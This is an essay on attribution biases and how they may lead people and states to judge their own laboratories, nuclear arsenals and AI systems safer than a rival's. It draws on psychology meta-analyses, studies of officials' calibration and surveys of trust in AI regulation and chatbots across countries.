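An accident should make managers raise their estimate of their own system's risk, but how far they raise it depends on what they think caused the accident. Suppose toxic gas leaks from a research laboratory. The laboratory's staff blame a faulty valve, and scientists at a rival laboratory blame a reckless institution. Both may be right, because a reckless institution can neglect its valves. But the staff will expect the risk to fall once they replace the valve, which they can do in an afternoon, while the rival scientists will expect it to stay high until the institution changes its habits, which may last for years.

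Psychologists call explanations of this kind attributions. Lumen Learning's textbook page *Social Psychology and Self-Presentation* describes how the psychologist Bernard Weiner classified causes as internal or external to the person, stable or unstable, and controllable or uncontrollable. Stability matters most for forecasts. If an engineer misreads a gauge because she is tired, the cause is internal but temporary, so the mistake gives little reason to expect another next month. A laboratory on a flood plain has an external but lasting problem, and its owners should expect another flood.

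### The actor-observer asymmetry

In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett claimed that people tend to explain their own acts by the situation and other people's acts by character, a pattern called the actor-observer asymmetry. A man who shouts at a waiter may blame the hour he waited for his food, while the diners at the next table decide he is a bully.

Jones and Nisbett thought the asymmetry had two causes. The first is that people know more about themselves than about others. The man remembers many meals at which he didn't shout, so he looks for something unusual about this one, but the diners have seen him only once. The second is that people tend to find causes in whatever holds their attention, and the man was watching the kitchen door while the diners were watching him.

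Michael Storms tested the idea about attention in 1973. He filmed strangers talking to each other while other participants watched. Talkers who later saw a video of themselves attributed their behavior to their own character more than other talkers did. Observers who saw the scene from a talker's point of view gave more weight to the situation.

The asymmetry became a standard part of psychology courses, and a Macmillan textbook presents it as a general tendency. According to *Actor–observer asymmetry*, an online encyclopedia article, more than 100 studies have tested it since 1971, though many were mainly testing something else.

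In 2006 Bertram Malle combined 173 published studies of how people explain their own behavior and other people's. The average effect was between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how he calculated it. Even at 0.095, a person explaining their own act would give a more situational explanation than a person explaining somebody else's only about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. After Malle corrected for possible publication bias, the average was zero. For decades psychologists had cited a handful of favorable studies, including Storms's, and overlooked many that found no asymmetry or the opposite one.

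The average combines different results for good and bad events. People did blame the situation more for their own bad events than for other people's, but they credited their own character more than other people's for good events. Jones and Nisbett's prediction is roughly right about accidents, but their two causes can't be the whole explanation, because the man in the restaurant knows as much about his good deeds as about his bad ones and doesn't see himself from outside in either case.

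Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson later argued that psychologists had been looking for the wrong difference. People often explain a deliberate act by giving the reasons for it rather than naming a trait or a circumstance. In six studies, they found no sign of the traditional asymmetry, but people cited reasons more often for their own acts than for other people's. If the laboratory had postponed an inspection, for example, its staff might say, "We thought the valve would last until June", and the rival might say, "They cut corners." The staff's statement may be true even if the decision was bad.

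There is stronger evidence that observers read too much into a single act. In a 1995 review with Patrick Malone, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert compared this mistake to seeing a balloon rise on a windy day and concluding that it contains helium. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even students who knew the writers had been assigned a side thought those who wrote for Castro liked him more than those who wrote against him. This doesn't contradict Malle's result, because people may exaggerate the role of character in their own acts too.

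Observers also make this mistake because they don't know what situation the other person was in. The rival's scientists may never have heard that the valve came from a defective batch. If so, they could reason well and still blame the institution too much.

### Credit for success and excuses for failure

Malle's split between good and bad events resembles self-serving attribution, the tendency to credit oneself for successes and blame circumstances for failures. Athletes show this tendency after real competitions, with an effect of 0.62 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 69 studies covering 10,515 athletes. The effect was about the same when athletes explained their team's results (0.63), though publication bias had probably inflated the figures somewhat.

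Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued in 1975 that people could take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure even if they had no wish to feel good about themselves. People usually expect to succeed, so they see success as their own doing and look for what went wrong when they fail. They also notice a closer connection between their efforts and the results when they are improving than when they keep failing. And they misunderstand contingency, judging whether an action works by the times they took it without considering the times they didn't. Miller and Ross found some evidence that people take credit for success, but very little that they protect themselves by making excuses for failure.

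The laboratory's staff may be reasoning in this innocent way. If the laboratory has run for ten years without a leak, they will naturally ask what was different on the night of the accident, and the answer is the valve.

Miron Zuckerman reviewed the evidence in 1979 and disagreed with Miller and Ross. He found self-serving explanations of both success and failure in most types of experiment, and thought that motives explained them better than expectations did. The two accounts are hard to separate because they usually predict the same thing, but they differ for people who expect to fail. If only expectations matter, such people should blame themselves for failure and credit luck for success, whereas if they want to protect their self-esteem, they should still make excuses for failure.

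*Attributing the causes of group performance* gives a reason to think that motives play some part. People give less self-serving explanations when the situation is clear, when their listeners know enough to contradict them or when later events could prove them wrong. The risk of contradiction shouldn't matter if people are just reporting what they expected. But it might change what they say without changing what they believe. The laboratory's staff could privately suspect their own maintenance and still blame the valve in public.

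*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) pooled 266 studies and provides the best estimate of the size of the effect. People gave more internal, stable and global causes for good events than for bad ones, by an average of 0.96 standard deviations. A global cause is one that affects many parts of a person's life. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating for a good event would be higher than one for a bad event about 75% of the time. Nearly all the groups showed the difference, which was largest among children and older adults.

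The effect is therefore large and reliable, but it doesn't measure how wrong people are. If a competent engineer succeeded because of her skill and failed mostly because of bad luck, her accurate explanations would look as self-serving as a boastful colleague's. Researchers could tell the two apart only by knowing what caused their results.

Mezulis and colleagues found a much smaller self-serving bias among people with depression (effect size 0.21). Depressed people may not protect their self-esteem in the usual way, or they may expect to fail, so the result doesn't settle Zuckerman's disagreement with Miller and Ross.

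The effect also differs between cultures. It was 1.05 standard deviations in samples from the United States, 0.70 in other Western samples and 0.30 in Asian ones. Heine and Hamamura's (2007) meta-analysis used a wider range of measures of how favorably people see themselves. Westerners showed a clear self-serving bias (0.87) and East Asians showed none (−0.01), with Asian Americans in between (0.52).

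If self-serving attribution were the main reason for trusting one's own technology, we would expect American managers to trust their own technology over a rival's by a wider margin than Chinese managers do. This prediction is shaky, because "Asian" covers very different countries and psychologists have mostly studied students. People might also be modest about themselves but proud of their group. Japanese students don't seem to fit this pattern, since they rated a family member and their university less favorably than Canadian students rated theirs. However, rating a university is quite different from explaining an accident at a national laboratory.

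### Explaining what groups do

The leak involves two institutions, so it matters whether people excuse their own group as they excuse themselves. In 1979 Thomas Pettigrew proposed that prejudiced people attribute a rival group's bad behavior to its character, but dismiss its good behavior as an exception or as the result of luck, unusual effort or special circumstances. He called this the ultimate attribution error.

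*Ultimate attribution error*, a WordDisk encyclopedia article, describes an experiment by Birt Duncan in which white American students watched one man shove another during an argument. They tended to explain the shove by the man's character when he was Black and by the circumstances when he was white. About three quarters of those who saw a Black man shove a white man called it violent, compared with about one in six of those who saw a white man shove a Black man. Race therefore affected how the students described the shove as well as how they explained it. Similarly, the laboratory's staff might call an accident a minor release of gas while the rival calls the same accident a disaster.

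Later research supports Pettigrew only in part. Miles Hewstone reviewed the published studies in 1990 and found that people tend to explain events in their own group's favor, but the evidence for Pettigrew's full claim was limited. Studies of Hindus and Muslims in India and Pakistan also had mixed results, with more favoritism toward people's own group than hostility toward the other. Psychologists have run similar experiments on American and Soviet actions.

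Favoritism would mainly make people underestimate the risk of their own technology, while hostility would mainly make them overestimate the risk of a rival's. Research on groups points somewhat toward favoritism, though research on comparative optimism found that people mostly overestimate other people's risk.

### The bias blind spot

Each laboratory might notice that the other is making excuses. People see bias in others more easily than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this tendency the bias blind spot in 2002. In their surveys, people said they were less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travelers at an airport.

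These comparisons have a familiar weakness, since most people can be less biased than average if a few are extremely biased. Pronin, Lin and Ross's other two studies are more convincing. In one, they described the better-than-average effect to participants who had just rated themselves above average and asked whether it had affected their ratings. Only about a quarter accepted that it might have made their ratings too generous. Most of the others said their ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest.

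In the other study, pairs of participants took a test, received high or low scores and explained the results. Participants said that their partner's explanation was biased but their own was not. The explanations were similarly self-serving, so participants had no good reason to judge them differently.

Pronin and her colleagues later suggested that people use different evidence to judge bias in themselves and in others. To check themselves for bias, people search their own thoughts, where they usually find no wish to deceive anyone. They can't search someone else's thoughts, so they look at what that person says and whom it benefits. The laboratory's managers remember sincerely trying to discover why the gas leaked, but when they read a competitor's incident report, they notice that the company benefits from blaming a valve. Both kinds of evidence have some value, but sincerity doesn't prove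 that an explanation is accurate, because people rarely notice their own biases.

Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people with greater cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger blind spot about their own biases. So we can't assume that clever managers who know about self-serving attribution will correct for it.

### Forecasting the next leak

As an invented example of how explanations affect forecasts, suppose there are 1,000 laboratories, 900 careful and 100 careless. A careful laboratory has a 2% chance of a leak in any year, and a careless one has a 20% chance. Replacing a single valve hardly changes either figure.

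In one year, 18 careful laboratories and 20 careless ones will have a leak. A laboratory that has just had one is therefore careless with a probability of 20/38, or 53%, and its chance of another leak in the coming year is

0.53 × 20% + 0.47 × 2% ≈ 11.5%

The staff who blame the valve don't treat the leak as evidence about their institution, so they still put the chance that the institution is careless at 10%. The rival's scientists, who blame the institution, put that chance at 80%.

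| Who is judging | Chance that the laboratory is careless | Forecast of another leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before the leak | 10% | 3.8% |
| The laboratory's staff, after the leak | 10% | 3.8% |
| An unbiased outsider, after the leak | 53% | 11.5% |
| The rival's scientists, after the leak | 80% | 16.4% |

Now suppose that the rival has had the same kind of leak, and that each side excuses itself and blames the other. Each puts its own risk at 3.8% and the other's at 16.4%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points, although their records are identical. About 7.7 points of the gap come from underestimating their own risk, and these would remain even if each side judged the other as an unbiased outsider would. The other 4.9 points come from overestimating the other side's risk.

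A gap can also arise without any accident, if people credit their own safe record to skill and a rival's to luck. After ten years without a leak, the chance that a laboratory is careless falls from 10% to about 1.4%, and the chance of a leak in the next year falls from 3.8% to about 2.3%. The staff are right to lower their estimate for their own laboratory, but they make a mistake if they still estimate 3.8% for a rival with the same record.

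Other evidence could still support either explanation of the leak. Suppose inspections are overdue at 90% of careless laboratories and 10% of careful ones. If the leaking laboratory's inspection was up to date, the chance that it is careless is only about 11%, and its staff's forecast of 3.8% is nearly right. If the inspection was overdue, the chance is about 91% and the forecast should be about 18%, so even the rival's forecast is too low.

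Here too, a gap can arise without bias, because the rival usually can't see the inspection records. If both laboratories have had a leak and both have up-to-date inspections, each can correctly put its own risk at about 4% and reasonably put the other's at 11.5%. That 7.5-point gap is almost as large as the one that excuses alone produced. If the two sides exchanged records and still disagreed about each other's risk, bias would be a more likely explanation.

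## States judging their own and their rivals' weapons

If gas leaked from an army depot, the government that owned it could blame a valve while a rival government blamed the regime. But many people contribute to a government's view of its weapons, and psychologists have rarely been able to test them. In the closest experiments, students judged the same act carried out by two different countries.

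### The same act by two countries

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stuart Oskamp found that American university students judged similar or identical actions more favorably when the United States had taken them than when the Soviet Union had.

Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, asked 320 college freshmen about 50 actions that both the United States and the Soviet Union had recently taken. The students almost always rated the American actions favorably and usually rated the identical Soviet ones unfavorably. The double standard was most extreme for warlike and competitive actions, which would include building and deploying weapons. It was fairly small for conciliatory actions and almost absent for actions that spread information freely.

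The students had a good reason to judge warlike acts this way. As with Wendt's warheads, it mattered to them who owned the missiles, because the American ones were aimed elsewhere. Their ratings can't reveal an own-rival gap, which concerns accidents, because the students rated how much they approved of an act, not how likely a weapon was to go off by mistake.

When Oskamp and Hartry gave students information presenting both sides, the students' attitudes became more neutral, and they thought less well of American warlike actions in particular. The information didn't change which country's missiles were aimed at them, so some of their earlier approval probably came from never having considered the other side's case. Some students may also have changed their answers because they guessed that the researchers wanted balanced ones.

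People in a third country have less reason to take sides. Eagles and Tobin (1992), in *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions*, gave American and French-Canadian students the same questionnaire, which combined those of Oskamp's statements that still applied with several new ones. Both groups showed the double standard, though the Canadians showed it less, so people can evidently favor a country that isn't their own. However, Canada belonged to NATO and had its own reasons to fear Soviet missiles, so students from a country allied with neither side would have made a better comparison.

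In a 1989 study by Sande and colleagues, American students attributed better motives to the United States than to the Soviet Union for the same actions. Motives matter more than approval for predicting what a country will do next. Someone who believes that the United States built a missile to deter an attack, and that the Soviet Union built an identical one to launch one, will expect the next Soviet missile to be more dangerous too. This bias is the national version of excusing one's own leak and blaming the rival's, but it affects fears of hostile use more than fears of accidents.

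### Confidence in nuclear control

Accidents depend on whether a state can control its own weapons. Weiner (2023) observes that accounts of nuclear near misses routinely suggest deterrence fails "safe", because cooler heads prevail, safeguards work and leaders choose not to launch. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has argued instead that luck played a large part in these outcomes.

The historical record can't settle this. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. We can work out how likely such a record is if the yearly chance of nuclear war had been constant:

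- At 1 in 1,000, the record would be about 93% likely.
- At 1 in 100, it would be about 46% likely.
- At 4 in 100, it would be about 4% likely.

The record makes a very high risk implausible, but it is weak evidence on whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. Both sides have the same record, so it can't show whose arsenal was safer.

In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger, and attributes it to failures to learn from past crises. His main case is France's experience of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He reconstructed it from previously unused documents, compared it with the experience of other nuclear states, and found that some sources of overconfidence were particularly acute in France. He also disputes the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution.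 This would matter most for a state that had only watched a crisis, since its leaders would have had less to fear.

But near-disasters might make leaders more careful. *What Luck Has to Do With It* (Kalanyos, 2025) studies two incidents from 1983, a year of severe tension between the superpowers. In September, a Soviet satellite system reported one incoming American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, checked another instrument, saw nothing and reported a false alarm. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. In November, NATO rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer, using realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union, which feared that a real attack might begin under cover of an exercise, put nuclear forces in Poland and East Germany on high alert. An American general, Leonard Perroots, saw reports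 of unusual activity but didn't raise NATO's alert level.

Kalanyos concludes that narrow escapes can make decision-makers more careful, because they are easy to remember and fear tends to make people avoid risks. He also draws on prospect theory, according to which people take fewer risks when they have something to lose than when they are already losing. Leaders who have just escaped a war are in the first position, since they still have peace to lose.

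The evidence is limited because both incidents happened within three months of each other and involved the same two opponents. Their effect is hard to separate from other changes in the relationship. The argument from prospect theory is also uncertain, since a leader who felt the country was losing ground during the crisis might take more risks.

Kalanyos and Pelopidas could both be right, because people learn caution from a near-disaster mainly when they believe that luck saved them. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, disputed the role of luck in it until late in his life. Someone who attributes a narrow escape to good management may become more confident.

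The September alarm also shows how fear of a rival can draw attention away from one's own equipment. Soviet leaders were constantly warning about an American attack, while the immediate danger that night came from a Soviet warning system that hadn't been fully tested. A Soviet launch would have been between an accident and hostile use, since officers would have ordered it deliberately in response to a false alarm. We don't know whether Soviet leaders thought American warning systems were worse than their own.

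### Biases in leaders and officials

The political scientist Rose McDermott (2026) links errors of this kind to findings from psychology. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* describes four biases that could affect how leaders handle nuclear weapons and new technologies.

Overconfidence is having more confidence in one's judgments than their accuracy justifies. McDermott's example is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft whose early supporters thought its technical problems could be overcome. Its crashes have killed more than sixty people. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own projects to go faster, cost less and succeed more often than they do. She cites Vladimir Putin's expectation that the war in Ukraine would last three days.

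People under the illusion of validity trust a prediction because it makes a coherent story. In an experiment by Scott Plous, people thought a nuclear war that followed a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war of any kind, which is impossible because the broader category includes the narrower one. The prominence effect comes from the need to justify a decision. National security is so easy to defend as a value that a leader can use it to excuse almost any amount of harm to others.

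The planning fallacy is the bias most directly relevant to the gap between how states judge their own weapons and their rivals'. McDermott notes experimental evidence that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but don't make this mistake about other people's. They base estimates for themselves on their plans, and estimates for others on past experience. If officials judged safety in the same way, they would think of their own arsenal's planned safeguards and the rival's past accidents. They could then be right about the rival's risk of accidents while underestimating their own.

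McDermott's article is a review with examples, so it doesn't measure how often leaders make these errors. Some of her claims are also stronger than the evidence. For example, she presents the actor-observer asymmetry as a general rule, though Malle found it only for bad events. Her example of Putin's failed plan for a three-day war is well chosen, but a fair test would also have to count the plans that went as leaders expected.

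Jeffrey Friedman, another political scientist, surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). The officials took the surveys at four military education programs between 2015 and 2023. Nearly three quarters were active-duty military, and most of the rest came from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 judgments in total.

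The officials were not well calibrated. People are well calibrated if 80% of the statements they call 80% likely are true. Friedman compared the officials with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, and with members of the public recruited online.

| Stated chance | True, for officials | True, for volunteer forecasters | True, for the online public |
|---|---|---|---|
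| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The volunteers answered different questions, so the comparison with them is loose. The online public took the same survey as one group of officials and did about as badly. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored each official by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

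Friedman randomly chose some officials to spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't read it (lower is better). That is an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they still did worse than someone who always said 50%. Each official took only one survey, so we don't know whether the effect would last a month.

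Friedman measured overconfidence as too much certainty in either direction, which is different from thinking one's own side safe. It can still widen the difference between two estimates. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that her own country's arsenal has a dangerous flaw and a 90% chance that the rival's does. Friedman advises officials to treat a likely claim as closer to 60% than 90%, and an unlikely one as closer to 40% than 10%. If she followed this advice, the difference would shrink from 80 percentage points to about 20. Her overconfidence would explain most of the original difference, but not why she thinks the rival's arsenal is more likely to be flawed.

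The officials also tended to believe whatever claim they were given. In one experiment, Friedman asked half of them how likely it was that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half the reverse. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the two average answers added up to 110%, when they should have added up to about 100%. If this applies to weapons, officials asked whether a rival's arsenal is less safe than their own would overstate the chance by about five points. They would also overstate the chance that their own is less safe, but nobody would notice unless someone asked them that question.

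American analysts may have made this mistake about a rival's weapons. In 2002 they concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but it was using them for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that they might have done better to weigh several possible uses for the tubes instead of focusing on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons.

### From individuals to states

Officials don't judge the safety of an arsenal alone, the way they answer a survey. Friedman points out that his results measure intuition, and that studies of officials' actual work have been mixed. Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident in 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East. American intelligence estimates of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons were very overconfident at first, but improved over time. A good intelligence service's procedures may therefore correct some of its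 members' errors, but they can also add to them, because discussion among people who already agree can push a group to a more extreme view.

A state can also become overconfident because of who rises to power. McDermott cites an argument that tyrants are especially prone to overconfidence, because exaggerated confidence helped them gain power and led them to trust their instincts. Once in power, they surround themselves with loyal people who rarely contradict them.

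Chatham House, a British research institute, cites findings that people trust their intuition more when they feel powerful or remember feeling powerful. Other researchers have struggled to reproduce effects based on remembering power, so these findings may be unreliable. The institute's example is the pressure that President Kennedy's military advisers put on him to invade Cuba in 1962. But Kennedy held back, even though he had more power than his advisers.

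A government could judge a rival's weapons to be more dangerous than its own even if its advisers are unbiased as a group, because of how it chooses which advisers to believe. Suppose ten advisers estimate the yearly chance of a serious accident at one of their country's missile bases. Their answers are 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10%. The true chance is 5.5%, so the advisers are right on average. If the minister promotes the adviser with the most reassuring answer, the government's estimate becomes 1%. Now suppose the advisers give the same ten answers for an identical base in a rival country, and the minister listens to the most worried one because underestimating an enemy seems unforgivable. The government will then put the rival's risk at 10%, nine percentage points above its own, although the two bases are equally dangerous.

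Bureaucracies can also filter out bad news, as happened with the Space Shuttle. If a base has ten mishaps in a year and each of three levels of command passes on 70% of those it hears about, the minister will learn of only three or four. Democracies have this problem too. McDermott describes how President Carter grew frustrated with his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, who opposed the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. Carter held the decisive meetings when Vance was away.

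Reports that filter out mishaps make a minister too confident about the country's own weapons, but they don't necessarily make the rival's weapons seem riskier by comparison. The rival hides its mishaps too, and if it hides nine out of ten, its bases will look safer than the minister's own. An intelligence service that looks hard for the rival's failures could make those bases look more dangerous instead.

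Secrecy about safeguards also makes it harder to compare arsenals. Each government knows more about its own locks and procedures than about its rival's, and this difference in information, described earlier, could lead two governments to judge the same weapons differently even if both reason well. A government that published its safeguards might reassure its rival, but it might also show the rival how to defeat them.

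Secrecy can also keep a state from learning about its own failures. The false alarm of 1983 became public only in the late 1990s, and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following procedure. An officer who saw this happen might well hesitate to do what Petrov did. Governments also often avoid measuring how accurate their judgment is. According to Friedman, American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy, partly because the results might expose analysts to too much criticism.

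### Optimistic people and pessimistic citizens

People often don't extend their optimism about themselves to their country, although we have assumed so far that they do. Galdi, Maass and Robbiani (2020), in *The bright side of pessimism*, studied residents of Southern Italy who earned between 1,200 and 1,800 euros a month. Some rated how likely various misfortunes were to happen to them in the next twenty years compared with similar people. Others rated Italy's risks compared with those of other countries. The scale ran from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above average).

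| Type of risk | People rating their own risk | People rating Italy's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, first study (306 people) | −0.75 | +1.10 |
| General, first study | −1.32 | +0.60 |
| Economic, second study (384 people) | −0.64 | +1.02 |
| General, second study | −0.56 | +0.71 |

In both studies, people thought they were safer than their peers but thought Italy was in more danger than other countries. Surveys in other countries have also found people who expect their own finances to hold up or improve while the national economy gets worse.

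The Italians may have been right about their country, since earthquakes, one of the general risks in the first study, are a serious danger in Italy. The second study took place in April and May 2020, during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers recruited acquaintances of the interviewers or of psychology students, so the sample doesn't represent Italy, let alone other countries.

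None of the questions was about weapons, and participants compared Italy with other countries in general rather than with an enemy. People can be pessimistic about their country's economy and still trust its army more than a hostile one. They can also believe their country means well but is badly run, so national pessimism doesn't contradict the double standard among American students. But it weakens any simple argument that states trust their own weapons because people are optimistic about themselves, since someone who thinks the government can't manage the economy may also doubt that it can manage a missile base.

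Galdi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to participants feeling more control over their own future than over Italy's, but perceived control explained only a small part of the difference for economic risks. In the first study, people rating Italy's economic risks were 1.85 points more pessimistic than people rating their own, and perceived control accounted for about 0.1 points, or one twentieth, of that difference. The second study gave a similar share. For general risks, the researchers detected no contribution from perceived control.

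Control could still matter more for officials than for citizens. A citizen can do little about a missile base, while the general in charge makes decisions about its safety every day. If a sense of control makes people optimistic, the general should think the base safer than citizens do, and this gap should be smaller for a rival's base. Researchers could test this by asking base commanders and civilians to estimate the accident risk of the same two bases from the same written descriptions. Commanders might also know more about how bases work, so the researchers would need to include officers who have the same training but have never commanded a base.

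## Citizens judging their own country's AI and a rival's

Officials rarely answer researchers' questions about their own weapons, but the public regularly answers polls about AI. The largest surveys ask whom people trust to regulate it, which shows whether they favor their own country. However, trusting a regulator is different from thinking an accident is unlikely.

### Trust in regulators

In early 2025 the American Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and another 3,605 in the United States. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how much they trusted China, the United States, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI effectively. The table counts people who had "a lot" or "some" trust.

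| Where people live | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | (own country) | 13% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |

Trust in one's own country to regulate AI was highest in India and lowest in Greece. Americans were divided, with 44% trusting the United States to do so and 47% not. Republicans and Republican-leaning people were more likely to trust it (54%) than Democrats and Democratic-leaning people (36%).

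The European Union is a useful comparison because for most respondents it is neither their own country nor a rival. Americans trusted it about as much as they trusted the United States, and fewer distrusted it (40% against 47%). The 31-point gap between their trust in the United States and in China therefore comes almost entirely from distrust of China. If Americans simply favored their own side, they should have trusted the European Union less than the United States too. The Japanese answers follow the same pattern.

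Indians seem to favor their own country much more, since twice as many trusted India as trusted the European Union. But about three in ten gave no opinion of the European Union and only 25% distrusted it, so some of the difference probably comes from people who know little about what European regulators do. Lack of knowledge explains less of their view of China, which 51% distrusted.

People don't always prefer their own country. In Greece, Kenya, Nigeria and Argentina, more people trusted China to regulate AI than trusted their own government. Nigerians may reasonably think that countries with large AI industries know more about regulating them, or they may think badly of Nigerian institutions.

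People's general opinion of a country strongly affects whether they trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. For China, the figures were 55% and 21%. Most of these people have probably never read an American or Chinese rule about AI, so they are likely relying on their view of the country as a whole. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party trusted their own country's ability to regulate AI more than other people did.

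Trust in China to regulate AI depends heavily on which countries are surveyed. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports a survey of 13,696 adults in 12 other countries, most of them middle-income. A median of 43% trusted China, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. These figures don't show that China gained trust between 2025 and 2026, because the two surveys covered different countries. In half of the 12 countries, people trusted their own country more than China, the United States or the European Union.

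In Japan, 7% of people trust China to regulate AI, compared with 79% in Nigeria. The two countries' relations with China explain this difference more easily than estimates of accident danger do, since a Chinese system is equally likely to escape its developer's control whether a Japanese person or a Nigerian is judging it. Some of the difference could reflect who would suffer from an accident, because Japan is closer to China, but distance would matter little if an AI system spread over the internet.

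### The same question in both rival countries

Pew did not survey people in China, so its data cover only one side of the rivalry. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) used parallel surveys in the United States and China. In both countries, respondents trusted their own government most and the rival country's least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between.

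The American half differs slightly from Pew's result, in which Americans trusted the European Union about as much as their own country. The wording of the question may explain the difference. In an earlier presentation, *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (2025), Li described the question as one about trust to lead global AI governance. An American could think European regulators are competent and still want Washington to lead.

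Li had predicted this pattern, arguing that citizens trust their own country more than others and that the difference grows when the other country seems hostile. The surveys are consistent with that, but a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are or that either side is biased. Each government would probably lead global AI governance in a way that suits its own citizens, so both groups may have been right to prefer their own government.

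Respondents who thought AI was good for society, or who favored international cooperation, trusted a wide range of actors more, including the rival government. Poushter and colleagues found something similar in 19 countries, where people who were more excited than concerned about AI had more trust in their own country to regulate it. It isn't clear whether optimism about AI leads people to trust regulators or the other way around.

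### Chinese users of Chinese and American AI

Surveys about AI products are somewhat more relevant to safety, because people judge the system itself. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Respondents rated DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and ChatGPT, an American one, on a scale from 1 to 5.

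The ratings covered both cognitive and affective trust. Cognitive trust is a belief that the system is competent and reliable. Affective trust is an emotional bond, shown for example by being willing to tell the chatbot how one feels. DeepSeek scored slightly higher on cognitive trust (3.58 to 3.50) and had a larger lead on affective trust (3.44 to 3.18).

Huang and colleagues also asked how much people trusted the Chinese government to manage AI, for example whether the responsible officials were trustworthy. They then estimated the chatbots' scores for people one standard deviation below and above the average on this measure.

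| Trust in Chinese institutions | Cognitive trust: DeepSeek | Cognitive trust: ChatGPT | Affective trust: DeepSeek | Affective trust: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People with little trust in Chinese institutions gave DeepSeek and ChatGPT almost the same scores. DeepSeek's advantage comes mostly from people who trust the government. Those people also rated ChatGPT somewhat higher than less trusting people did, perhaps because they are more trusting in general or tend to pick higher numbers on any scale. But high rather than low institutional trust was associated with 0.45 points more cognitive trust in DeepSeek and only 0.24 points more in ChatGPT.

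The study has several weaknesses as evidence of bias. DeepSeek may serve Chinese users better than ChatGPT does. The sample leaned toward students, whose average age was 19. Everyone in it had used foreign AI despite Chinese restrictions, so they may like ChatGPT more than most of their compatriots do. The survey also took place at a single time, so it can't show that trust in the government causes trust in DeepSeek, and pride in China might lead to both.

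*Which AI do you trust?*, an article in Melbourne Asia Review, describes Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang's analysis of 20 interviews held in Shanghai in early 2025. Seventeen of the interviewees strongly preferred Chinese AI, but rarely for technical reasons. Some wanted their data to stay in China, where they could complain to somebody if it leaked. A teacher who prepared lessons with a Chinese chatbot said that using it was like supporting her own team.

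One graduate student used DeepSeek because she worried that ChatGPT might send her data to the American government. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT, because the Chinese government wouldn't find out. Both worries were about hostile use, in one case by her own government. None of the interviewees quoted in the article worried that a chatbot might escape its developer's control.

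### One chatbot with two nationalities

In a 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, Americans talked to the same chatbot under either an American or a Chinese label, which avoided the differences between DeepSeek and ChatGPT. The Chinese label lowered trust in the chatbot's good will but not in its competence, much as institutional trust in the Chinese survey mattered more for affective than for cognitive trust. Liu and colleagues then tested whether this suspicion affected participants' behavior.

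Each participant stated an opinion on one of two topics, government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot then argued against that opinion for three rounds. Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a scale where 100 meant complete agreement. The rise did not differ significantly between the two labels, and the data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect on persuasion as if it had one. Participants also considered the two chatbots about equally objective afterward.

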